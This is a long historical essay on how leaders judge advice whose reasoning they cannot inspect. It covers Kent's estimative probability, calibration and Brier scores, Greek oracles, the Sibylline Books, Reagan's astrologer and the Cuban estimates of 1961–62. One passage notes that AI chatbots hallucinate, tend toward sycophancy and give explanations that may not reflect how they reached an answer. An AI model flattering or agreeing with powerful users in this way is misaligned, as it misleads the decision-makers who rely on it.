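# How leaders have weighed opaque advice in crises, from oracles to AI forecasts

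## Opaque advice and how leaders judge it

Opaque advice is advice whose reasoning or evidence the recipient cannot inspect. Heads of government rely on it in crises because they usually cannot find out for themselves what they most need to know, such as whether an enemy means to attack. It has come from oracles, astrologers, spies, intelligence agencies, war games, computer models and, in the last few years, AI chatbots. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have tried to explain why leaders trust some of these sources and disregard others, and which institutions have kept leaders from trusting or disregarding advice for bad reasons.

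President George W. Bush received advice of this kind in 2007, when Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed him about al-Kibar, a site in Syria where the government was building a nuclear reactor. Hayden had no doubt what it was for: "This is part of a Syrian weapons program. Of course it is." But the CIA could find no plant for reprocessing the reactor's fuel and no sign of work on a bomb, so Hayden could offer the judgement only with "low confidence". Bush's doctrine allowed a pre-emptive attack only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike. Israel bombed the site later that year. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser retell the episode from Hayden's memoir in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

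An opaque source is an adviser, document or machine whose reasoning or evidence the decision-maker cannot inspect. Often the reason is secrecy, as when an agency conceals its informants even from most of its own government. A computer model's data may be public, but its method may be too complex for a president to follow. Other advisers claim access that nobody else has to a god, the stars or the private thoughts of a foreign ruler. Opacity also comes in degrees. Bush learned much more from Hayden's remark about the missing facilities than he would have from a verdict alone.

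Leaders cannot govern without opaque advice, so they have to decide how much weight to give it. Overreliance means giving a source more weight than its record and evidence justify, and neglect means giving it less. Both terms describe the leader's judgment rather than the outcome, since a leader may sensibly discount a weak warning that proves correct. Psychologists have studied versions of both mistakes in how people use machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

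### Estimates, games and models

An intelligence estimate is a formal written judgement by intelligence agencies about something unknown, such as another state's plans. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, used an airfield to explain what goes into one. A reconnaissance photograph shows that the airfield exists. The aircraft parked there strongly suggest that it is military, but that is an inference. Its owners may not yet have decided whether to lengthen the runway. Kent wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that most of what leaders want to know must be inferred or has not yet been decided. In his day, the Office drafted an estimate from the agencies' written contributions, about twenty experts reworked it, and a committee of agency representatives made the final revisions. An agency that still disagreed could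 add a dissent to the joint text. Leaders received the finished wording but little of the argument behind it. The estimators also could not easily decline a question. Kent describes officials who demanded figures for Chinese missiles years ahead and threatened to ask someone less expert instead. *Beacon and Warning*, a history of the Office, calls the Office's predictive record "decidedly mixed".

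A war game is an exercise in which people play the sides of a conflict and their choices produce the outcome. Typically a control group writes an opening scenario, teams decide what each country does, umpires rule on the consequences, and the teams move again. Senior leaders seldom watch the whole game. They hear a summary such as "the attacker won in ten days", which leaves out who played, how the umpires ruled on doubtful points and what the scenario assumed. A single play is also only one of very many possible paths, so it is weak evidence of how likely its ending is. Games are better at revealing moves the planners had not thought of.

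Forecasting models calculate an outcome, or its probability, from data and a set of rules. Their rigour can mislead a leader who sees the output of only one model, because it doesn't show how much models disagree. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that climate scientists run detailed simulations that leave little room for personal hunches, yet teams using different data or models often reach substantially different results. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are even harder to inspect, because their rules emerge from training on enormous quantities of text and were not written by people. A chatbot will give reasons on request, but it generates them the same way it generates answers, and they may not describe the computation behind the answer. These models also produce fabrications, commonly called hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. And they are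 prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the person asking, which is a problem in an adviser to powerful people.

### How likely, and how well founded

Advice about an uncertain matter carries two pieces of information, and confusing them has caused a good deal of trouble. Estimative probability is how likely analysts say something is, in words or as a percentage. Analytic confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. The chance of drawing a diamond from a shuffled pack of cards is only one in four, but the evidence for that estimate is very strong. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning an election may have studied excellent polls that show a tie, or may not have looked at the race at all.

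Kent's best-known example is NIE 29-51, a March 1951 estimate on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of the Board of National Estimates, the panel that had agreed the wording, and found that each had meant something different, ranging from 20 to 80 to 80 to 20.

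A gap of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a precaution would cost 40 percent as much as the damage from an invasion, and would prevent all of that damage. It is worth taking if the chance of invasion is above 40 percent. The United States should have taken it on Kent's reading but not on the lowest member's. The text both had approved allowed either reading, so it could not settle the decision.

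The same sentence of the estimate blurred the odds further by mixing them with a statement about analytic confidence. It began with an admission that no one could determine which course the Kremlin would take, then cited the extent of military and propaganda preparations in the satellite states. The analysts could see preparations but had no knowledge of any decision in Moscow. A reader could easily take this thin evidence to mean a small chance of attack. If Kent had written the sentence alone and separated likelihood from confidence, it might have given odds of about two to one for an attack, with low confidence.

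Kent's remedy was a table matching terms to odds. "Almost certain" would mean about 93 percent, give or take 6; "probable" about 75, give or take 12; then came "chances about even", "probably not" at about 30, and "almost certainly not" at about 7. "Possible" was for things to which no one could attach odds, and writers were never to strengthen it with an adjective. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" thought the precision was bogus, and Kent gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. David Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, confirmed the problem, finding general agreement about what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. American guidelines now ask analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately.

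Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable analysts could hold, and the likelihood that more work would change the answer. The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why the third part matters separately. When officials first told President Obama in the autumn of 2010 that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, Obama sent them to look for more evidence. By the following spring they still could not identify the occupants, but they had run out of ways to try, and every week of delay raised the risk that the occupants would leave. Obama ordered the raid even though the CIA officer in charge of the search put the odds that bin Laden was there at 95 percent and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put them at 60. At al-Kibar, the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and the agencies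 could go on watching it, so Bush lost little by waiting.

Officials seem able to use these distinctions when someone spells them out. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officers and civilians at the US National War College short scenarios, including a hostage rescue in which the hostages had either a 60 or a 75 percent chance of being in the building. The scenarios also randomly varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether further study might change their minds. Each of these three factors separately affected how the officials judged the proposed action. But a two-paragraph scenario has none of the pressure of a real decision, and Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no actual case in which officials had discussed all three factors together.

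### Checking the odds against events

Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951, but that does not prove Kent's 65 percent estimate wrong, since an event with a 65 percent chance fails to happen about one time in three. Estimates like his can be judged only as a collection. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To compute it, one sorts a forecaster's statements by probability and counts how many in each group came true. Here is an invented record of twenty forecasts.

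| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.21 |

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 30 percent but overconfident by 30 points at 90 percent. The last column is used to calculate the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the upper group, the six hits add 0.01 each and the four misses add 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. The score for all twenty forecasts is 0.27. Answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did worse than that despite plainly knowing something. Saying 60 percent instead of 90 would have lowered the score to 0.225. But good calibration isn't enough to make advice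 useful. Nine of the twenty events happened, so a forecaster who said "45 percent" every time would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events were more likely.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, ran this test on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four defence colleges, which made the survey part of their courses, and in most cohorts over 90 percent took part. Each official put a probability on 30 to 40 statements. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. Across 63,130 answers, the officials were badly overconfident. Statements they thought 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they thought 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time.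 When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of the officials would have done better by answering "50 percent" every time.

Friedman also found that people lean towards saying yes. For example, half of a group might be asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the same question with the names reversed. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. Apparently people find it easier to imagine how a proposition might be true than how it might be false, so a leader who asks only "will they attack?" may get a higher figure than one who asks what the other side is likely to do.

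A brief warning can reduce some of this overconfidence. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of the officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The gain was real but modest, and they still scored worse than if they had professed ignorance on every question. Because each official took the survey only once, the study cannot show whether the lesson lasted.

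These were quick survey answers with nothing at stake, and Friedman treats them as evidence about intuition. Finished intelligence can err in the other direction. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whose work Friedman reviews, scored 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them systematically underconfident. Perhaps drafting and review make analysts too cautious. If so, overconfident leaders may often be reading over-hedged papers, and the two errors don't reliably cancel out.

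### Which information leaders attend to

Better-calibrated estimates help only if leaders use them, and there is evidence that leaders often rely on other information when judging an adversary's intentions. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She proposed that leaders favour vivid, personal information that fits their own theories, while intelligence agencies favour what they are equipped to collect, which is mostly counts of weapons. Her account differs from two theories in international relations, one predicting that observers judge intentions by an adversary's military strength, and the other that they look for actions with serious consequences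 for the adversary, such as an invasion or a binding treaty, and ignore mere words.

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, notoriously misjudged Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote privately that he was "a man who could be relied upon", and told the Cabinet much the same. Some ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was a better guide. But the British Chiefs of Staff, who counted divisions, did little better. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the military attaché in Berlin gave the date as autumn 1939.

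Personal impressions do not always mislead. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his mind about Soviet aims, while formal intelligence estimates still described Gorbachev's concessions as a manoeuvre. The CIA failed to foresee either the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan or Gorbachev's unilateral cuts in conventional forces. Yarhi-Milo does not try to decide who read the adversary correctly, and her three cases, all of Western democracies facing dictatorships, are a narrow base. They do show that leaders and agencies relied on different evidence. Sometimes the agencies deferred to the leader. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence director, recalled that a president who had just met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev might well understand him better than analysts who never had. The president was then the source with special access, and the analysts could not inspect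 his reasons either.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform* (2006) that policymakers say they want the best intelligence but in fact do not, because good intelligence tends to raise doubts and challenge policy. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises a later article in which Jervis traced this to the demands of the job. A president has to sell a policy to the public and be able to sleep at night, and both are easier if one option looks better than the others in every respect. Even good news can be unwelcome, as when the CIA told Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, which undercut the domino theory behind his Vietnam policy. Jervis saw this resistance as more than weakness, since a leader's visible doubts can spread down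 the ranks and ruin a policy before it starts.

Friction between leaders and analysts is normal, and hard to interpret from outside. A president who sends an estimate back with questions may be checking the work or demanding a different answer, and Jervis suspected that observers choose between these explanations based on whether they like the policy. Analysts also face pressure to agree at lower levels. John Mohr (2023), in *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, recalls an officer who wanted intelligence staff to "sing from the same sheet of music" as the command they served.

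Governments have therefore looked for protections that do not require the leader to follow the reasoning. These include the dissent note and the devil's advocate, a person or unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. Independent corroboration, meaning confirmation from a source that could not share the first source's error, is probably the most valuable protection and often the hardest to get in time.

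Leaders' methods for judging opaque advice have worked much better in some crises than in others. The results depended a good deal on how much of the reasoning the leader could see and whether anyone had kept a record of the source's past advice. It also mattered whether the advice agreed with what the leader already believed, because leaders seldom question welcome advice. Another factor was who controlled access to the leader, since aides could block objections. Finally, it mattered whether any check was in place at the time of the decision that could have caught a mistake.

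## Oracles in Greece and Rome, and an astrologer in the Reagan White House

Some of the oldest recorded attempts to check an opaque source of advice involve oracles and seers. Ancient governments had rules for who could consult them, who heard the answer and what the answer could change. In an excerpt from her book *Prophecy*, published by Literary Hub in 2026, the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls divination the cutting-edge method of decision-making of its day, a craft for which people trained. A ruler who believed in the gods could still doubt a particular priest, and so still had to decide how much weight to give the advice.

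### Croesus tests the oracles

Croesus ruled Lydia, a rich kingdom in what is now western Turkey, in the middle of the sixth century BC. After Cyrus of Persia overthrew Croesus's brother-in-law, the king of the neighbouring Medes, Croesus began to think of attacking Persia before it grew stronger. He wanted a god's opinion first, so he tested several oracles to learn which to believe, according to the Greek historian Herodotus in *Herodotus, Selections, Part I*. He sent messengers to six Greek oracles and one in Libya, with orders to ask on the hundredth day after they left what the king was doing at that moment, and to bring back the answer in writing. On that day, Croesus boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, which he thought nobody could guess. The Pythia, the priestess who spoke for Apollo at Delphi, described the smell of tortoise and lamb, with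 bronze beneath and above.

Croesus's test of the oracles was fairly good, because every oracle got the same question on the same day and he chose the answer himself. He judged that Delphi had passed, and also the oracle of the hero Amphiaraus, though Herodotus could not find out what that one had replied. But Croesus needed a forecast of a war, and an oracle that could perceive a present secret, such as what was in a cooking pot in Sardis, his capital, might still be unable to predict the future.

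Croesus then sacrificed three thousand animals and sent Delphi 117 ingots of gold and gold alloy, along with a golden lion. After this he asked whether he should march against the Persians and whether he should find allies. Both oracles replied that if he marched he would destroy a great empire, and advised him to ally with the most powerful of the Greeks. Croesus was overjoyed and gave every man at Delphi two gold coins. He then asked whether his dynasty would last, and was even more pleased when the Pythia told him to flee once a mule became king of the Medes.

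The forecast about the empire would come true whichever side lost, so it gave Croesus no information about who would win, whereas Kent's "serious possibility" at least ruled something out. Croesus had better advice at home from a Lydian named Sandanis, who pointed out that the Persians wore leather and drank water. Croesus would be risking everything he had to conquer a people with nothing worth taking. Anyone could check these reasons, but Croesus ignored them. After an indecisive battle he went home and disbanded part of his army for the winter. Cyrus followed him and took Sardis after a siege of fourteen days. When the captive king sent to Delphi to complain, the Pythia answered that he should have asked whose empire she meant. She said Cyrus was the mule, because his mother was a Median princess and his father a Persian of lower rank. Croesus admitted that the mistake was his.

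The classicist Arieti thinks this verdict is unfair. If the god had meant Croesus's own empire, he had no reason to tell Croesus to find allies, since Croesus could lose a war without them. Taken together, the two pieces of advice pointed to a Persian defeat. Arieti is probably right about the reading, but Croesus could easily have asked again, since his gifts had won him the right to consult the oracle ahead of others. The Spartans did ask again when Delphi told them to recover the bones of the hero Orestes and they could not find the grave. They may have learned caution from an earlier attack on the city of Tegea. They had brought chains for the prisoners that a Delphic verse seemed to promise, but they lost and were put in the chains themselves.

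The whole tale needs some caution, because Herodotus wrote about a century later and the story of the test flatters Delphi, which had an interest in explaining how such a generous client came to ruin. Véliz describes the sanctuary as a commercial enterprise and notes that Herodotus himself reports accusations that its priestesses took bribes. She also retells Lucian's exposure of Alexander of Abonoteichus, a prophet of the second century AD who kept a file of his important predictions and, when one failed, destroyed the record and wrote a better one.

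### The wooden wall

In 480 BC, as the Persian king Xerxes advanced on Greece, the Athenians also consulted Delphi. In Macaulay's translation, *The History of Herodotus*, the priestess Aristonike calls the envoys wretched and tells them to flee. They refused to take that answer home and asked for another. The second response also foretold destruction, but added that a wooden wall would survive to help the Athenians, and that "divine Salamis", an island off their coast, would destroy the children of women. The envoys wrote this down and took it to the assembly, the meeting of citizens that decided Athenian policy.

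There the citizens argued about what the verses meant. Some older men took the wall to be the Acropolis, the citadel of Athens, which a thorn hedge had once enclosed. Others thought it meant the fleet, but the professional readers of oracles objected that the line about Salamis foretold a defeat there. They advised the Athenians to settle in another country instead of resisting. Themistocles, a politician, replied that the god would hardly have called the island "divine" if Athenians were going to die there. In Godley's translation of Herodotus's *Histories* (1920), the Athenians "judged him to be a better counsellor than the readers of oracles". They manned their ships, and that autumn the Greek fleet won the battle of Salamis. A few people who had taken the wall to be the Acropolis barricaded it with timber, and the Persians killed them.

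Themistocles was not a neutral interpreter. A few years earlier he had persuaded the Athenians to spend the revenue of their silver mines on warships, and his reading of the oracle called for using them. Some historians also suspect that someone revised the lines about Salamis after the battle. Still, the Athenian procedure had advantages over Croesus's. Everyone in the assembly worked from the same written text, and anyone could challenge an interpretation, including the experts'. Although the citizens could not inspect how the Pythia had arrived at her verses, they could publicly debate whether the verses supported a plan, and they knew how many ships they had.

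### Nicias and the eclipse

In the summer of 413 BC an Athenian army was failing in its siege of Syracuse, in Sicily. Its generals finally agreed to leave by sea, in secret. They were ready to sail on the night of 27 August when the full moon was eclipsed. Most of the soldiers urged them to wait, and Nicias, the senior general, refused even to discuss leaving until "thrice nine days" had passed, as the army's seers prescribed. Thucydides, in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), calls him "somewhat over-addicted to divination". The Syracusans heard about the delay and attacked. They beat the Athenian fleet in the harbour, blocked its way out, destroyed the army as it tried to escape overland, and put Nicias to death.

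Plutarch's life of Nicias, written some five centuries later, portrays him as a superstitious man terrified by something he did not understand. *A Note on the Theiasmos of Nicias in Thucydides* (Marinatos, 2022) argues that Thucydides meant something milder. The Greek verb usually translated as "addicted" often means taking someone's side, as a politician sides with a party. On this reading, Thucydides was complaining that Nicias sided with the seers on a question that belonged to generals. Nicias had not been credulous before. When other prophets promised Athens success in Sicily, he argued against the expedition with calculations of supplies and cost. Marinatos suggests that he gave way in 413 because an open split with the seers could have caused a mutiny.

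That is plausible, and it matters for judging him, because a leader may follow an opaque source that he doubts if his followers believe it. But it explains a short delay better than a refusal to discuss the question for nearly a month. Nicias could also have argued for a shorter wait. Plutarch reports that Nicias's most experienced seer had recently died, that other authorities thought three days' caution was enough, and that the historian Philochorus considered an eclipse a good omen for fleeing men, who need darkness. In 357 BC the Syracusan exile Dion saw an eclipse just before he sailed against the city's tyrant. He sailed anyway and drove the tyrant out.

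Advice that changes only the timing of a plan can do serious harm when delay is dangerous. The seers advising Nicias accepted the generals' plan to leave Sicily and changed only the date, but that was enough to wreck it, because the plan depended on leaving before the enemy noticed.

### The Roman Senate takes control

Private individuals could consult Greek oracles, but EBSCO's *Sibylline Books* notes that Rome restricted its own collection to state officials. According to a legend told by the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, an old woman offered King Tarquin nine books of prophecy at a very high price. When he laughed at her, she burned three, then three more, and he finally paid the full price for the last three. These were the Sibylline Books, oracles in Greek verse attributed to a prophetess called the Sibyl. They were guarded by a board of priests, which had two members at first, ten from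 367 BC and fifteen from 81 BC. Only the board could read the books, with the help of public slaves, and *The Case of Apollo and the Sibylline Books* emphasises that it needed the Senate's authorisation to do so. Tradition held that Tarquin had one of the first keepers sewn into a sack and thrown into the sea for betraying the books' secrets.

The procedure usually began with a prodigy, an event such as a rain of blood that Romans took as a sign that the gods were angry. The Senate decided whether it was serious and which priests should handle it. If it chose the board, the priests searched the books in private and reported the passages they thought relevant. If the Senate accepted the report, the magistrates then announced the rites. Romans normally used the books to ask how to regain the gods' favour, not who would win a war, and the answer was usually a ceremony, a sacrifice or a new temple.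 The consuls, the two annual heads of government, remained in charge of the war.

O'Brien and Vervaet (2020), in *Priests and Senators*, argue that these rules served the Senate much more than they restrained it. After Hannibal beat a Roman army at the river Trebia in the winter of 218 BC, frightened people in Rome reported one prodigy after another, and the Senate ordered the board to consult the books. The board had previously prescribed one or two rites at a time, but now it prescribed so many that they occupied almost the whole city. The historian Livy wrote that the rites did much to relieve people's minds. The Senate ordered five such consultations between 218 and 216. In 181 BC a plague had killed so many people that undertakers could scarcely cope, yet in O'Brien and Vervaet's account the Senate acted when the consuls reported that they could not raise 8,000 infantry and 300 cavalry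 from the allies to put down a revolt in Corsica and Sardinia.

The priests and the Senate overlapped closely. Of the 29 members of the priests' board whose names survive from its foundation to 104 BC, 15 became consuls and 9 held lower offices. These figures probably exaggerate the overlap, because ancient writers were more likely to name famous men. An episode from 143 BC is better evidence. The board warned repeatedly, without being asked, that a new aqueduct should not reach the Capitol, Rome's sacred hill, but the builder, a well-connected magistrate, got his way.

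It is harder to show that senators were cynical. O'Brien and Vervaet infer motives largely from who benefited, and some of their own evidence suggests real belief. Livy wrote that the plague and prodigies of 181 frightened the senators themselves. On three occasions the board recommended burying Greeks and Gauls alive, which the historian Zsuzsanna Várhelyi explains as an outlet for the strain of constant war. A consultation could calm both the public and the senators, and an adviser's dependence on the government does not prove that the government disbelieved the advice. The rules clearly restrained individuals, but no comparable check applied to the Senate when it was united. A general could not obtain a Sibylline verse for himself, and a priest could not publish one on his own authority.

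The board of priests was divided in 56 BC, when Ptolemy XII, the exiled king of Egypt, wanted a Roman army to restore him. After lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the board found a verse advising Rome to give an Egyptian king friendship but not a large force. A tribune, Gaius Cato, made the priests reveal it to a public meeting before the Senate had approved its release. Cicero wrote privately that his fellow senators were backing the religious objection less out of religious feeling than out of ill will and disgust at the king's bribes. The governor of Syria restored Ptolemy with an army the next year anyway.

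Private prophecy rivalled this system, and the state suppressed it. In 213 BC, with Hannibal still in Italy, crowds in the Forum took up foreign rites. According to *Tanta religio et ea magna ex parte externa (25.1.6-12)*, a study of that crisis, the minor magistrates could not cope, and the urban praetor, the magistrate in charge of the city's courts, ordered the new religious texts to be confiscated. They included two prophecies by a seer called Marcius. One seemed to foretell Rome's disastrous defeat at Cannae, which had happened three years earlier. The other promised that the Romans would drive out their enemies if they founded games for Apollo. In the passage of Livy that appears in Le Mans Université's *Driving out the peoples' foe* (2021), the fulfilment of the first made people believe the second. But nobody had seen the first until after the battle, so it was no evidence of foresight.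 The Senate had the board check the verses against the Sibylline Books, and the games went ahead. The check was not independent corroboration, because the Senate controlled both the question and the people who answered it.

Augustus, the first emperor, went further and decided himself which prophecies would survive. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Augustus*, he collected the anonymous and little-regarded prophecies in circulation and burned more than two thousand of them. He kept only a selection of the Sibylline Books, in two gilded cases under a statue of Apollo.

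### Joan Quigley and the Reagans

On 30 March 1981 John Hinckley shot and nearly killed President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Merv Griffin, a television host and friend of the Reagans, told Nancy Reagan that Joan Quigley, a San Francisco astrologer they both knew, had seen in her charts that the day was dangerous. By Mrs Reagan's account, she telephoned Quigley and was soon consulting her regularly about which days were safe for her husband. She passed Quigley's advice to the staff who ran his schedule, first Michael Deaver, the deputy chief of staff, and from 1985 Donald Regan, the chief of staff. She wrote that when she told the president, he did not object but warned her that it might look odd if it came out.

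The astrologer's role became public in May 1988 with Regan's memoir, *For the Record*. Regan wrote that, during his time in the White House, the Reagans cleared virtually every major move and decision with a woman in San Francisco who drew up horoscopes and whose name he did not know. He kept a calendar on his desk with good days in green ink, bad days in red and doubtful days in yellow. Nearly all his examples concerned when the president could travel, speak or hold a press conference. The most serious was from early 1987, when Reagan was recovering from surgery and the Iran-Contra scandal was at its height. His administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Regan wanted the president to appear in public and answer questions, but Mrs Reagan, citing the astrologer's bad days, wanted him kept at home.

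The president responded that astrology had never influenced any of his policies or decisions. His spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, conceded that Mrs Reagan had taken an interest in it, especially since the shooting. In her own memoir, *My Turn* (1989), she wrote that Quigley's advice had concerned only the timing of events, particularly trips out of town, and never politics.

Quigley claimed far more in *What Does Joan Say?* (1990). She wrote that she had chosen the times of press conferences, major speeches, and Air Force One's take-offs and landings. She also said she had worked through Mrs Reagan to turn the president away from his "evil empire" view of the Soviet Union before he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985. In her opinion, no astrologer had played so large a part in affairs of state since the time of the Roman emperors.

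All of these witnesses had an interest in the story. Mrs Reagan had helped to force Regan out in February 1987, and his book was partly revenge. The Reagans wanted to avoid ridicule, and Quigley was promoting her book and her reputation. The most credible claims are therefore those that witnesses made against their own interest or that opponents agreed on. By that standard, Quigley's influence on the president's timetable is well established, because Regan asserted it and both Mrs Reagan and the White House spokesman admitted it. The extent of her influence is much less certain. Regan usually learned of it through Mrs Reagan, and could not tell which objections came from the astrologer and which came from Mrs Reagan's own worries. Mrs Reagan may sometimes have cited astrology because it was harder to argue with.

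Quigley's claim about Soviet policy has almost no support beyond her own word, and the dates make it less plausible. Reagan gave a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. Yarhi-Milo's study of Reagan's second term traces his later change of mind to his meetings with Gorbachev, and this explanation is well documented. Picking the hour of a summit does not mean Quigley decided what Reagan said there.

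Still, Regan's complaint about early 1987 has some force. Keeping a president from the press for weeks during a scandal is a decision about how to handle the scandal, whatever the reason for it, unlike moving a routine flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. Yet both could be called "only timing", as could the delay after the eclipse at Syracuse. Mrs Reagan was unsure whether the advice worked. She observed that nothing like the shooting happened again, but presidents are rarely shot, so seven years without another shooting could not show whether Quigley had any skill.

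The secrecy did more harm than the astrology. At Athens the experts had to defend their reading of the oracle against Themistocles in front of the citizens. In Rome the books were secret, but several hundred senators knew of each consultation and could reject the result. In the White House two people exchanged the question and answer by telephone, and the officials who had to rearrange the schedule could not ask how sure the astrologer was or what she had been right about before. A president who consults a chatbot alone puts his staff in much the same position. Regan could have objected openly while he was chief of staff, but only by embarrassing the president. He published the story fourteen months after he left.

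## Cuba, 1962: the estimate that was wrong and the photographs that replaced it

Soon after John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reviewed a secret CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles on the island to start overthrowing Fidel Castro. Their *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan* gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, whose staff wrote the review, later said that this had meant odds of about three in ten. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* describes a talk in which Friedman tells this story and adds that the writers had not wanted to use a number. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* recounts a training workshop for forecasters where people took the phrase to mean anything from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60.

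The Chiefs did give reasons, and a careful reader would have found them discouraging. The landing force had 826 infantry against Castro's 32,000 soldiers and police and at least 200,000 militia. None of the exiles had practised an amphibious landing. The Chiefs' opinion of how well the exiles would fight rested on "second and third hand reports", so the Chiefs recommended sending officers to look. They also wrote that the Cuban army would eventually destroy the beachhead without a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcement. It was never clear whether the CIA expected an uprising. At the inquiry Kennedy ordered afterwards, officials played the idea down, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, asked why, in that case, they had acquired weapons for 30,000 men. The exchange appears in a history of the inquiry on the National Security Archive's website.

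The review was also out of date by the time of the landing. The Chiefs had assessed a site near mountains where the exiles could join guerrillas if they lost the beach. Kennedy wanted a less conspicuous landing, so the planners moved it to the Bay of Pigs, which lay behind a swamp and far from the mountains. The CIA never gave him new odds, according to The Bulwark's *I’ve Seen People Misuse Intelligence Before. It Never Ends Well*. The exiles landed on 17 April 1961, and within three days Castro's forces had killed or captured nearly all of them. The CIA's inspector general, whose report the National Security Archive (2026) summarises, concluded that officials should have gone to the president and told him to stop.

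*The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* recounts how the defeat made Kennedy reconsider the advice he was getting. Dulles, the CIA's director, resigned that November. Kennedy brought a retired general, Maxwell Taylor, into the White House for a second opinion on military plans. He told the Joint Chiefs to bring him their views directly and to think beyond purely military questions. Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen began to join discussions of foreign policy, where they could ask questions that specialists would not. The CIA started the President's Intelligence Checklist, a short daily digest. Kennedy and his staff also became much more suspicious of the CIA and the military, and their suspicion had mixed results the following year.

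### The September estimate

In late July 1962 Soviet ships began to arrive in Cuba in unprecedented numbers, and by 9 August the CIA was telling Kennedy that at least half of some 32 ships were probably carrying arms. On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed launch sites for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile that could shoot the plane down. That day the State Department's head of intelligence asked for an estimate of what Moscow was doing. The heads of the intelligence agencies approved the estimate, Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, on 19 September.

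The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that the Soviets were arming Castro mainly to deter an American attack on him, and that building a base for offensive weapons would be self-defeating because it might provoke one. It said Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. Medium-range missiles, which could hit American cities, would bring a considerable military advantage, but it judged a submarine base likelier. It considered either incompatible with Soviet practice and with "Soviet policy as we presently estimate it", so the estimators were partly relying on their own earlier opinion. They gave no odds for the missiles, although their chief, Sherman Kent, had campaigned for estimates to state odds clearly.

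The estimators relied mostly on precedent. They wrote that Moscow had not installed such missiles even in its satellites, though historians have since found that it briefly did so in East Germany in 1959. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) described how his office had reviewed the caution of Soviet leaders in earlier crises, considered how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba, and assumed that Moscow must know of that anger. Kent wrote that the record "shouted out its negative" to the idea that the Soviets would run so great a risk "in Cuba of all places".

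No agency added a dissent note, but the director of the CIA disagreed. John McCone, a Republican engineer and businessman who had replaced Dulles, had raised the possibility of medium-range missiles on 10 August and again with Kennedy on the 22nd and 23rd. He then left for his honeymoon on the French Riviera and argued with his agency by cable. The messages are in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*. He had no photograph or agent's report, and on 7 September he called his view a "hunch", but he reasoned that anti-aircraft defences on this scale cost too much to make sense unless they were there to hide something from American planes. On 16 September he added that the Soviets could ship in missiles and control equipment as a package and have them working within hours of clearing a site and pouring a modest concrete pad. When he read the estimate's conclusions, he replied that a missile base would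 give Moscow something to trade in every other dispute, so it might take an unexpected risk to get one.

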